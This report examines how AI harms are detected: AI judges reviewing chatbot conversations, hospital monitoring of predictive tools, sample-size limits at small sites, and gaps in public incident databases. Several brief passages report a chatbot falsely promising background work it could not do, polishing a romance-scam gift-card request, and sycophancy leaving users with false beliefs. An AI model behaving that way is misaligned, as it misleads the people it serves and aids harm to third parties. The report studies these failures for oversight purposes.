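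Some of the failures would have been hard to recognise without the user's reaction. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but the wording could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user reported that all their data was gone. The code would have been right if the user had wanted the rows deleted, so a judge who saw only the request and the code might well have passed it. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

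To check the method, Sheahan had the judges compare GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges weren't told what to look for, but they found differences that users and OpenAI had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. This shows that the judges can detect real patterns, though a stronger test would be to find a pattern that nobody knew about and confirm it independently.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as other conversations to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood is useful for deciding where to look first, but most violations occur in other conversations. If moods worsened in 5% of conversations, and violations were twice as common there as in the rest, those conversations would contain only about a tenth of all violations.

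Searching for conversations where the mood worsened is especially likely to miss sycophancy, because people enjoy it. The false beliefs in the Claude study would also be hard to find this way, since the users who held them tended to approve of the conversation. Sheahan reports that the judges found some failures that users did not appear to notice, but these were in conversations where the mood had worsened for some reason.

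Harm to other people is hard to detect because the victim isn't in the conversation. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges looked at the conversation only because the user's pleas for money resembled distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

The method should improve as models do. On conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's older models o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and at judging how serious the problems were. But OpenAI deliberately made problems more common in this test than in real traffic, so in ordinary use the same model would raise more false alarms for every problem it found.

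### Who notices first

Automatic monitoring is older and more developed for technical faults than for harmful replies, but people still find many of the technical faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which lets other companies run OpenAI's models. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automatic monitors detected the rest. People reported only 13.7% of the incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

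Cloud engineers use "incident" for almost any fault in a service, whether or not it hurts anyone. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, 49.8% were slowdowns or outages and 35.7% were failures to set up a model or other resource. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a content filter that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. The finding that people reported 38.3% of incidents is therefore mostly about reliability, and it doesn't measure the share of AI harms that people report.

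Monitors that track failed requests can miss invalid output. One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm whenever more than 4% of a service's requests failed within an hour. A request that returns a confident but wrong answer still succeeds, so this kind of monitor doesn't detect it. Chen and colleagues found that reports of invalid output often came from users. Monitors for AI services were also less accurate than those for other services, with false alarms making up 11.0% of the incidents they raised, compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

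Part of the gap between 38.3% and 13.7% comes from the AI services' immaturity. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The data also end in early 2024, before companies had AI judges as capable as the ones in Sheahan's work, so the share may be lower now. Neither percentage includes faults that both monitors and users missed, such as subtle errors, because Microsoft had no record of them.

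Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as evidence that automatic detection is not enough, and argue that for harms with diffuse effects, companies may depend entirely on reports from the people affected. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but the Claude study suggests that some of the people most affected are satisfied with what the chatbot told them, so they are unlikely to report it.

Outsiders can sometimes test a safeguard with very few cases. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports tests of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. If those were 13 independent trials, the result would show with 95% confidence that the alerts work no more than about a fifth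 of the time.

The trials were not really independent, because all the accounts were new. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have been over by then. According to 凤凰网, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with several weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects had led to an alert. Tests on a dozen new accounts can't show how well the alerts work for established users, but OpenAI could find out from its own records by counting how many conversations on sensitive subjects in fully linked accounts led to an alert, and how quickly.

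## Why small deployments miss their own harms

A hospital can also check an AI tool against its own records, but many don't, and one that does may have too few cases to learn anything. More staff and money can help a small hospital start monitoring, but it will still have the same number of patients. The best evidence on both problems comes from US hospitals.

### Which hospitals monitor their AI

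In 2024, 58% of US hospitals that already used *predictive AI* (tools that estimate a risk, such as that of sepsis) monitored all or most of their models after installing them, and 79% monitored at least a few. These figures come from a 2025 brief by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, on a national survey by the American Hospital Association. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the first figure as 58.1% and describes it as the share of hospitals that monitored their AI after installing it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) repeats it incorrectly as the share of US hospitals that did any monitoring.

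In 18% of hospitals, the person who answered, typically the chief information officer, didn't know whether anyone was monitoring the AI. If that figure has the same denominator as the other 21%, as it appears to, only about 3% of hospitals reported no monitoring. But if the head of IT doesn't know, probably no one is bringing the results together.

Conteh and colleagues add that most of the hospitals that monitored did not continuously check for *drift*, meaning changes in patients, equipment or practice that can make a model less accurate. The survey had no question about drift, so it can't support that claim.

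ONC also breaks the 58% down by type of hospital. Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and are at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

| Type of hospital | Monitored all or most models | Comparison group | Monitored all or most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 53% | 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Rural | 51% | Urban | 62% |
| Critical access | 47% | All others | 61% |
| Independent | 38% | Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% |

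The gap between independent hospitals and members of a system is 24 percentage points, twice the gap between the smallest hospitals and the largest. Having no sister hospitals to share the work may therefore matter more than having few beds. This is uncertain, because many independent hospitals are also small and rural, and ONC did not adjust for the overlap.

Lack of money is probably one reason small deployments miss their own harms. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes an analysis of the previous year's survey, in which hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models locally. Weaker evidence comes from a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, reported by Advisory Board (2025). Small hospitals in that survey planned to spend a median of 2.3% of the relevant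 budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large health systems. Since small hospitals also have smaller budgets, the gap in dollars must be much wider.

The survey may make hospitals look more careful than they are. Hospitals described their own practices, and only 51% responded. Huang and colleagues found that nonrespondents were more often small, rural and independent. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. The survey also didn't define "monitoring", so a yearly check could count as much as a daily one.

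Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found that one check a year was a realistic possibility. The chief medical informatics officer of a major academic centre said it had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had started with an annual check. None of the experts described a well-resourced, structured monitoring plan, even at large academic hospitals. One had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. Another said that developers watch how a model performs at a large academic health system but have no idea how it performs at a community care centre in southern Idaho, and predicted that it would break there unnoticed.

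Nearly all the experts knew that models deteriorate, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain the lack of monitoring. Owens and colleagues suggest that the lack of monitoring may be partly strategic, because the law doesn't always hold an institution liable for harm it never knew about. A hospital that starts to measure its failures may therefore take on legal risk.

The monitoring question also covered only predictive AI, and hospitals have since adopted generative AI faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that in 2024, hospitals that thoroughly evaluated their predictive AI were more likely to be planning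 to use generative AI than to be using it already, so the early adopters were not always the most careful.

A hospital that doesn't monitor its own AI tools can't assume that the manufacturers do. Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The review counted only the plans that manufacturers had put in their approval documents, so some of the other 91% may be monitored too.

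### How long a small hospital waits for an answer

Even a hospital that monitors every model may not be able to tell whether one has become worse. Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should be statistically valid, meaning that its error rates are known in advance. For a hospital that wants to know whether a tool's performance has dropped, this requires several things:

- *A baseline*: how well the tool performed before, written M₀.
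- *Labelled outcomes*: the true answer for each patient, so that the hospital can calculate current performance, M₁.
- *A tolerated drop*, τ (tau): the largest decline that the hospital would accept. The test asks whether M₀ − M₁ is greater than τ.
- *A tolerated false-alarm rate*: how often the test may report an excessive drop when there is none.
- *A stopping rule*: when to check, and what result ends the wait.

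Suppose a small hospital admits 2,000 patients a year, of whom 40 develop sepsis. In the developer's tests, the hospital's AI alarm caught 80% of sepsis cases. The hospital will tolerate a drop of five percentage points, to 75%, and a 5% risk of a false alarm, and it wants 80% statistical power. If the alarm now catches only a share p of cases, the number of sepsis cases needed to show it is

n = [z_a × √(0.75 × 0.25) + z_b × √(p(1 − p))]² / (0.75 − p)²

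where z_a is 1.645 and z_b is 0.842, as in the earlier formulas. The table compares this hospital with a large one that has 1,000 sepsis cases a year.

| Share of cases the alarm now catches | Sepsis cases needed | Wait at the small hospital | Wait at the large hospital | Extra cases missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 483 | 12 years | 6 months | 48 |
| 60% | 57 | 17 months | 3 weeks | 11 |
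| 50% | 21 | 6 months | 8 days | 6 |

The small hospital can detect a collapse within a year, but the software would probably go out of use before the hospital could detect a moderate decline. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) ask how many patients a hospital must misclassify before it can detect a drop in performance. In this example, if the alarm's catch rate falls to 70%, a hospital must misclassify 48 more patients than it would have at the baseline rate. That number is the same for both hospitals because it depends on how many cases they need, not on how long they take to collect them.

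Checking more often doesn't solve the problem. If the small hospital tests each year's 40 cases separately, it has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the fall to 70% in any given year. If the alarm's true rate is exactly 75%, just within the limit, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 12 such tests will wrongly put it below the limit. Sequential designs avoid this by requiring very strong evidence at early checks and less at later ones. They can detect a steep decline sooner, but a small hospital still needs hundreds of cases to detect a moderate one.

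The 12-year estimate also depends on the developer's 80% being the right baseline for this hospital, which it may not be. Owens and colleagues cite an analysis of five years of diagnostic AI research, which found that 71% of the studies used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and that 34 states contributed no data. At a hospital in one of those 34 states, the same alarm might catch only 70% of cases because the patients differ from those in the tests.

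Measuring a local baseline would solve that problem, but the baseline would be imprecise. After a year, the small hospital would have an estimate based on 40 cases, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Even if it then collected unlimited new cases, it would have only about a 20% chance of showing that a fall from 80% to 70% exceeded its five-point tolerance, because the new cases would not reduce the uncertainty in the baseline.

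Labels are another difficulty. To find the cases that the alarm missed, somebody has to review patients for whom it never sounded. Hospitals can use billing codes or laboratory results instead, but Dolin and colleagues warn that these can be inaccurate and become less reliable over time. Andersen and colleagues also explain that a model that influences the outcomes it predicts can seem to get worse when it hasn't. If an alarm leads to early treatment and the patient never deteriorates, a correct warning may look like a false one.

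Some methods avoid labels by checking whether incoming data have changed. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) tests one on 90,581 chest X-ray studies that Massachusetts General Hospital collected over two years. The method compares each 30-day window with a reference period, using the images, information about the patients and scans, and the model's outputs. It detected a large shift in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the state.

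But the shift didn't show whether the model had become less accurate. It became worse at detecting enlarged hearts and better at detecting cloudy areas in the lungs. Its accuracy in detecting collapsed lungs had varied so much even in the reference period that the researchers couldn't tell whether drift caused later changes.

The 30-day windows were a compromise between delay and the noise of small samples. Massachusetts General took about 3,800 of these X-rays a month. A hospital that takes 2,000 a year would need almost two years to collect as many. It could use fewer X-rays per window, but the results would be noisier.

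Small hospitals also have little practical guidance to follow. Andersen and colleagues found 39 publications on methods for monitoring clinical AI, but only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic. They found one guideline, which included little about which measures or statistical tests to use. There is even less guidance for generative AI, because someone has to judge whether each text is accurate and safe. Dolin and colleagues exclude generative AI from their framework.

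### Systems whose developers see no logs

When a clinic uses a chatbot over the internet, the developer may have a record of the conversations, even if it leaves business traffic out of its analysis, as OpenAI did in its replay study. The developer of an *open-weight* model usually has no record, because it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can run the model on their own computers.

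*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open-weight models make it harder for developers to observe incidents, and that incident reporting should therefore cover the whole supply chain. The paper doesn't measure how many incidents developers miss, but its basic point is hard to dispute, since a developer can't search logs it never receives. The deployer has the logs, but a small deployer may go years without an incident.

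Deployers can also change a model, for example by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on new data such as a hospital's own notes. About half of the AI-using hospitals in Richwine and colleagues' survey had "self-developed" AI, which the researchers think mostly means commercial models modified with, for instance, custom instructions. Larger hospitals were more likely to develop their own tools. Independent hospitals were much less likely to do so than hospitals in a system, so they probably more often share a vendor's product, and its faults, with other hospitals.

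Every modified version of a model may inherit a fault from the original, so cases from different sites are still evidence about the same problem. But a fault introduced by one hospital's fine-tuning exists only in that hospital's version. Tests of the original model can't detect it, and neither can other hospitals' use of the original. If the hospital uses its version 2,000 times a year, those are the only uses anywhere in which the fault could appear that year.

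Huang and colleagues report that the share of AI-using hospitals unsure who developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A jump this large may partly reflect how people filled in the form. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who made a model can't warn the developer about a fault, or learn that another hospital has already found it.

Services in minority languages can be just as isolated. Suppose an advice service runs an open-weight model in a minority language and holds 5,000 conversations a year. If a harm occurs once in 20,000 conversations, the service would need 12 years for a 95% chance of encountering a single case. Ten local services, each running its own copy of the model, would hold 50,000 conversations a year between them, but nobody would have the combined record. A company that runs a large chatbot at least has all of the chatbot's conversations in that language.

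With specialist software, even the combined record may be small. If 30 centres worldwide treat a rare disease and each uses an AI tool for 50 patients a year, the total is 1,500 uses a year. Reaching 60,000 uses would take 40 years, even if the centres cooperated perfectly. The developer would have to rely on careful testing and investigating individual cases, because the statistics would never be strong enough.

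When a hospital uses software that a vendor built on another company's model, the vendor may know how often people use the product, while the hospital knows what happened to the patients. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that developers track drift and system stability while the organisations using the product monitor its safety in practice. They acknowledge that this may be limited because data is split between organisations. They also doubt that complaints and reports of serious events alone are enough for generative AI in health, yet a small site may have nothing else.

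### Do small deployments do enough harm to matter?

A regulator with a limited budget could reasonably decide to ignore small deployments. A clinic that expects 0.1 injuries a year expects one in a decade, while a large chatbot that gives 100 dangerous answers a day may do more harm than that in an afternoon. An hour spent reviewing the chatbot's logs will almost certainly find more harm than an hour spent on the clinic's. This reasoning is sound for a scheduling tool that one clinic built for its own use. *AI Monitoring*, guidance from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US nonprofit, similarly recommends much closer monitoring of tools that influence the treatment of acutely ill patients than of scheduling tools.

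The reasoning fails when many small sites use the same system. Half of the 559 critical access hospitals in ONC's survey, or about 280, used predictive AI. Suppose all 280 used the sepsis alarm from the example and each had 40 sepsis cases a year. If the alarm went from catching 80% of cases to 70%, the hospitals together would miss about 1,120 more cases a year, but each would miss only four more.

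If each hospital relied on its own records, it would miss about 48 extra cases before it had enough evidence to detect the fall, and together the hospitals would miss more than 13,000 extra cases. If they combined their records, they would have the 483 cases they need in about 16 days, after missing 48 extra cases in total. The hospitals don't all use the same sepsis alarm, but 90% of the critical access hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their electronic records supplier, so many of them could easily share a fault.

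Totals also don't measure the risk to each patient. A faulty alarm is as dangerous for a patient in a small hospital as in a large one. The risk may even be higher in a small rural hospital if the developer tested the alarm on patients from big cities. Ignoring small sites would then give the least protection to the patients who are most at risk.

A small deployment can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The number of people who use such a system is a poor guide to how much damage it can do.

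The objection is still a good reason not to require every clinic to run its own statistical monitoring programme. A clinic could pay for one, follow every rule Dolin and colleagues set out, and learn almost nothing about rare harms. It would do better to use methods that work with few cases.

### What small sites do better

A small site can often review every use of its AI system. A clinic with 2,000 uses a year has about eight per working day. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take 100 hours a year, which is a lot for a busy clinic but possible. The reviewers wouldn't need an automatic detector, so they would avoid its false alarms. They would also have the patient's record and could ask the doctor what happened next. If they confirmed even one case of a rare harm, it would be more informative than years of clean records, as Kaur's calculations suggest.

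Where people monitor AI at all, they already commonly review cases by hand. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, several radiologists described comparing the AI's results with their colleagues' reports, which is relatively simple. But ten participants weren't yet monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. Many answers therefore described how participants had first evaluated a tool. The study suggests that regional networks could support small hospitals with fewer resources.

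Small sites are also well placed to notice failures that are common locally but rare elsewhere. Suppose an AI tool makes errors in 1% of cases everywhere, and at one clinic it also misreads the local laboratory's units, which causes errors in another 5%. The clinic would see about 120 errors a year instead of 20, and its staff would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these new errors within about 11 days. In a network with 800,000 uses a year, the same fault would raise the total from about 8,000 errors to 8,100, an increase small enough to be chance, so someone who looked only at the total would miss it.

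Staff who know the work can recognise that something is wrong before anyone has defined what counts as an error. Owens and colleagues' experts described clinical staff who noticed that a tool wasn't behaving as its developers intended and told them. Familiarity with patients should help too, since a nurse who has known a patient for years may spot a false statement in an AI-written summary that a stranger would accept. Familiarity helps less with missed diagnoses or unequal treatment, which a single case may not reveal.

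People don't always fix the failures they notice. IHI gives the example of a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. It passed the usual accuracy test, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not come back. If a care team gets ten such alerts a week and only one or two are right, the staff will soon notice without any statistics. IHI expects them to start ignoring the alerts. That saves them wasted work, but they will also miss the correct alerts, and the developer may never hear about the problem.

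The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that monitoring is more useful where someone local can interpret a warning and has a way to get the problem corrected. A small clinic may have a nurse who spots a fault in the first week but nobody whose job is to report it.

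## What public incident reports record and leave out

If the nurse's discovery reaches a journalist, it may end up in a public database where other clinics, and perhaps the developer, can find it. The two best-known databases of AI harms take most of their cases from the news.

Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database by hand. Anyone can submit an article, a court filing or a social media post, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing entry or falls outside the database's scope. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom had come across an article and passed it on.

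The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, *hazards* (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. The documentation gives both 10 and 30 as the number of events kept each day. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study.

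The OECD's higher count doesn't mean it has found six times as many separate harms. Its monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, so it is likely to treat a lawsuit or long investigation that appears months later as a new event. Editors at the AI Incident Database try to attach later articles to the original entry. The OECD monitor also picks up articles about general trends.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

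Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. The 40 sepsis cases that go undiagnosed each year because of the AI tool in the 400 clinics would have to pass all six.

- *Detection*: someone notices that the patient had sepsis and that the clinic missed it.
- *Attribution*: someone realises that the AI tool contributed.
- *Recording*: someone writes this down, and the record survives.
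- *Disclosure*: the record reaches a person who reports it publicly.
- *Capture*: a contributor or a news-gathering program finds the report.
- *Scope*: the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

The table compares these 40 patients with 40 people injured by driverless taxis. All the percentages are invented, and each applies only to the cases that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | Missed sepsis: share passing | Cases left | Taxi injuries: share passing | Cases left |
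|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 20 | 100% | 40 |
| Attribution | 20% | 4 | 95% | 38 |
| Recording | 50% | 2 | 100% | 38 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 0.2 | 90% | 34 |
| Capture | 25% | 0.05 | 70% | 24 |
| Scope | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 24 |

The taxis would produce 24 entries a year and the sepsis tool one entry every 25 years, although both harm the same number of people. Fixing a single filter would not help much. Even if the clinics disclosed every case they recorded, the sepsis tool would produce only one entry every two and a half years.

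Real pass rates are mostly unknown, but surveys of fraud victims give some idea of one. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of mass-market consumer fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Those victims could see their loss on a bank statement, so people may report less visible harms even less often.

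The scope filter can exclude harms that are already common without AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The 400 clinics miss 440 sepsis cases a year with the tool and would miss 400 without it. Judged by the outcome alone, each of the 440 cases would probably have been missed anyway, so none would qualify. To include one, an editor would need evidence about the individual patient, such as a note that the doctor had planned a blood test until the tool advised against it.

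A study that compared all 400 clinics and found the 40 extra cases would not count as an incident either. Under the guide, editors use a separate category, *issues*, for studies that report a pattern without identifying particular events. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call the database's definition of an incident "eventy" because a risk qualifies only once it has led to an actual event. That rule is sensible for a catalogue of events, but it excludes from the incident count the only kind of evidence that can reveal a small increase in a common harm.

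The harms most likely to get through all six filters are sudden, dramatic and obviously connected to AI, with English-speaking victims who can attract attention. Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm that rarely gets through, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Rating the severity of each entry can't make up for this. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which grades incidents in the AI Incident Database from negligible to catastrophic, warns that its scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

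The database does include some harms from small sites. In September 2026 it added the case of an Australian patient whose urologist's AI scribe falsely wrote in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The error was in writing, she knew it was false, and the national broadcaster ran the story. If the scribe had left out a symptom instead, she might never have known.

### Why a rising count proves little

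According to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article in TIME, reported incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that pass all six filters

The number of entries in a public incident database would rise by 50% if AI systems became 50% more dangerous, if they became half as dangerous but people used them three times as much, or if journalists covered 50% more cases and nothing else changed.

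The share of harms that gets recorded changes over time. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Editors also search for older cases, especially in non-English media, so totals for past years keep growing. Many of the 109 entries added from February to April 2026 came from these searches (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). In September the database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader system to track his estranged wife, which a local television station had reported in October 2022.

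Coverage can also move in the opposite direction from the harm. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites an aviation study that found news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that a different bias will become more important for AI, because journalists lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine. The OECD finds that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In November 2024 it changed how it classifies events, and it is still relabelling the older ones, so a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the new method.

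Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies' safety. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. Since ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, OpenAI would probably be near the top even if its products were safer than everyone else's.

### Separating harm from exposure

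Mengesha and colleagues' framework is meant to avoid this problem by estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods. The analyst first writes a question that specifies the people or things at risk, what exposes them, which events count as harm, and the period. The result falls into one of four categories.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure growing | Mitigating | Escalating |
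| Exposure shrinking | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence is too weak to tell, the answer is "unclassifiable".

The framework works best where the law requires reports. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven grew faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. Their model assigns 91% to "mitigating". The mileage is partly extrapolated from Waymo's announcements, but only a large error would reverse the result.

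Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users seek support about them. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many cases of harm each one described. The model found two entries for 2024, with one suicide each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

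Six of those 12 entries were about individual people, and three were about safety tests that had drawn harmful replies. The other three were composites, each covering many events. One was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI. Another was about OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the third was an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm, including suicide. The last two account for almost the whole total, and the individual cases, the ones journalists and courts have examined, barely affect it.

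The entry about OpenAI's estimate is a poor measure of harm. It counts people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT answered them badly. It is also dated 2025 because OpenAI published the estimate that October, although users surely had similar conversations in 2024. The count therefore depends partly on which companies publish such figures, since one company's disclosure can add thousands of cases. Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026.

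The OECD's monitor showed a similar jump, from eight matches in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates, one case from 2024 and three from 2025 remained. If four cases fell at random across the two years, at least three would land in the second year 31% of the time. The AI Incident Database's two entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025 can't establish a trend either. The framework itself says an analyst should draw no conclusion about the trend if either year has fewer than three full matches.

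Mengesha and colleagues therefore rely on other data for their main estimates. They estimate that there were 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million went badly, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million went badly. To estimate the number of conversations, they applied OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every chatbot and every month since January 2024, so the estimated growth in exposure comes entirely from growth in the number of users. To estimate how many went badly, they multiplied by the share of bad answers in OpenAI's tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

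OpenAI chose hard conversations for those tests, so the 60% figure probably far overstates the rate in ordinary use. The trend is more believable because it fits the 65% cut in bad answers that OpenAI estimated for real traffic.

The classification comes from comparing the growth of harm and exposure on a logarithmic scale:

ln(4/2.4) − ln(12/4) = 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59

A negative number means the harm rate fell. Mengesha and colleagues assume with 95% confidence that each harm estimate is within a factor of two of the true value, and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. Together these errors give the result a standard deviation of 0.58, which puts it only about one standard deviation below zero. By this calculation, there is roughly an 82% chance that the harm rate fell by more than about 5% and a 14% chance that it rose by more than that.

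The framework then moves some of that probability to "unclassifiable" because the direction is uncertain. The final weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. These are less precise than they look, since the error factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses. The model also treats the errors as unrelated, even though the harm estimates were calculated from the exposure estimates. If the number of users is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction and the harm rate doesn't change.

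Mengesha and colleagues examined three more questions, about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams, and found all three unclassifiable. For the arrests, they estimated that the share of US jurisdictions whose police use facial recognition rose from 27% in 2024 to 32% in 2025. But the only known wrongful arrests are those that reached the courts or the press, and that record is too incomplete to show whether harm was growing faster or slower than use.

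### Reading phases from incident reports

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify types of incident by phase, as health officials do with epidemics. The six phases are no known cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, a steady level without effective controls, a steady level with controls, and rare cases under control. This is meant to let a government choose a response based on the phase even when it can't measure the harm rate. Several members of the group are also on Mengesha and colleagues' team.

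Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to test whether the AI Incident Database alone could identify the phases. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days, which gives an unusually complete record. Over 85 months, the database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series had a correlation of only 0.12. When they assigned a phase to each month from each source, the phases matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

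Missing reports explain only part of this disagreement. The database's 75 incidents include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas supervised by a human driver, and journalists are more likely to cover serious crashes than minor ones. But someone with only the database could not correct for these differences.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the database as one source among several. As a demonstration, they read the reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Their reading is plausible, but it is weak evidence for their conclusion because they already had the state's collision data and no independent panel tried the same task.

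Deepfake incidents show how much the classification of a trend can depend on judgement. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher, after adjusting for media attention and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Under their rules, the later period counted as steady with controls, but they changed the label to steady *without* controls because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. Mengesha and colleagues asked a narrower question about investment scams in 2024 and 2025, and declined to classify the trend.

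### Incidents involving children

A larger collection of reports makes it easier to see what kinds of harm become public. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded each incident for the type of harm and the failure most directly responsible.

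Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 cases, a third of the total. Another 409 involved psychological harms, including compulsive use (79 cases) and self-harm (69). Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents to the way people or organisations had deployed the system and 196 to a technical failure of the model. They conclude that testing models isn't enough to protect children.

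That conclusion is reasonable, but the proportions may not hold for harms that never become public. A reporter can easily see that a school or an app used AI inappropriately, but may not be able to see a fault inside a model. Coders could also assign only one main failure to each incident, the one closest to the harm, which favours causes in deployment over earlier ones. Their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

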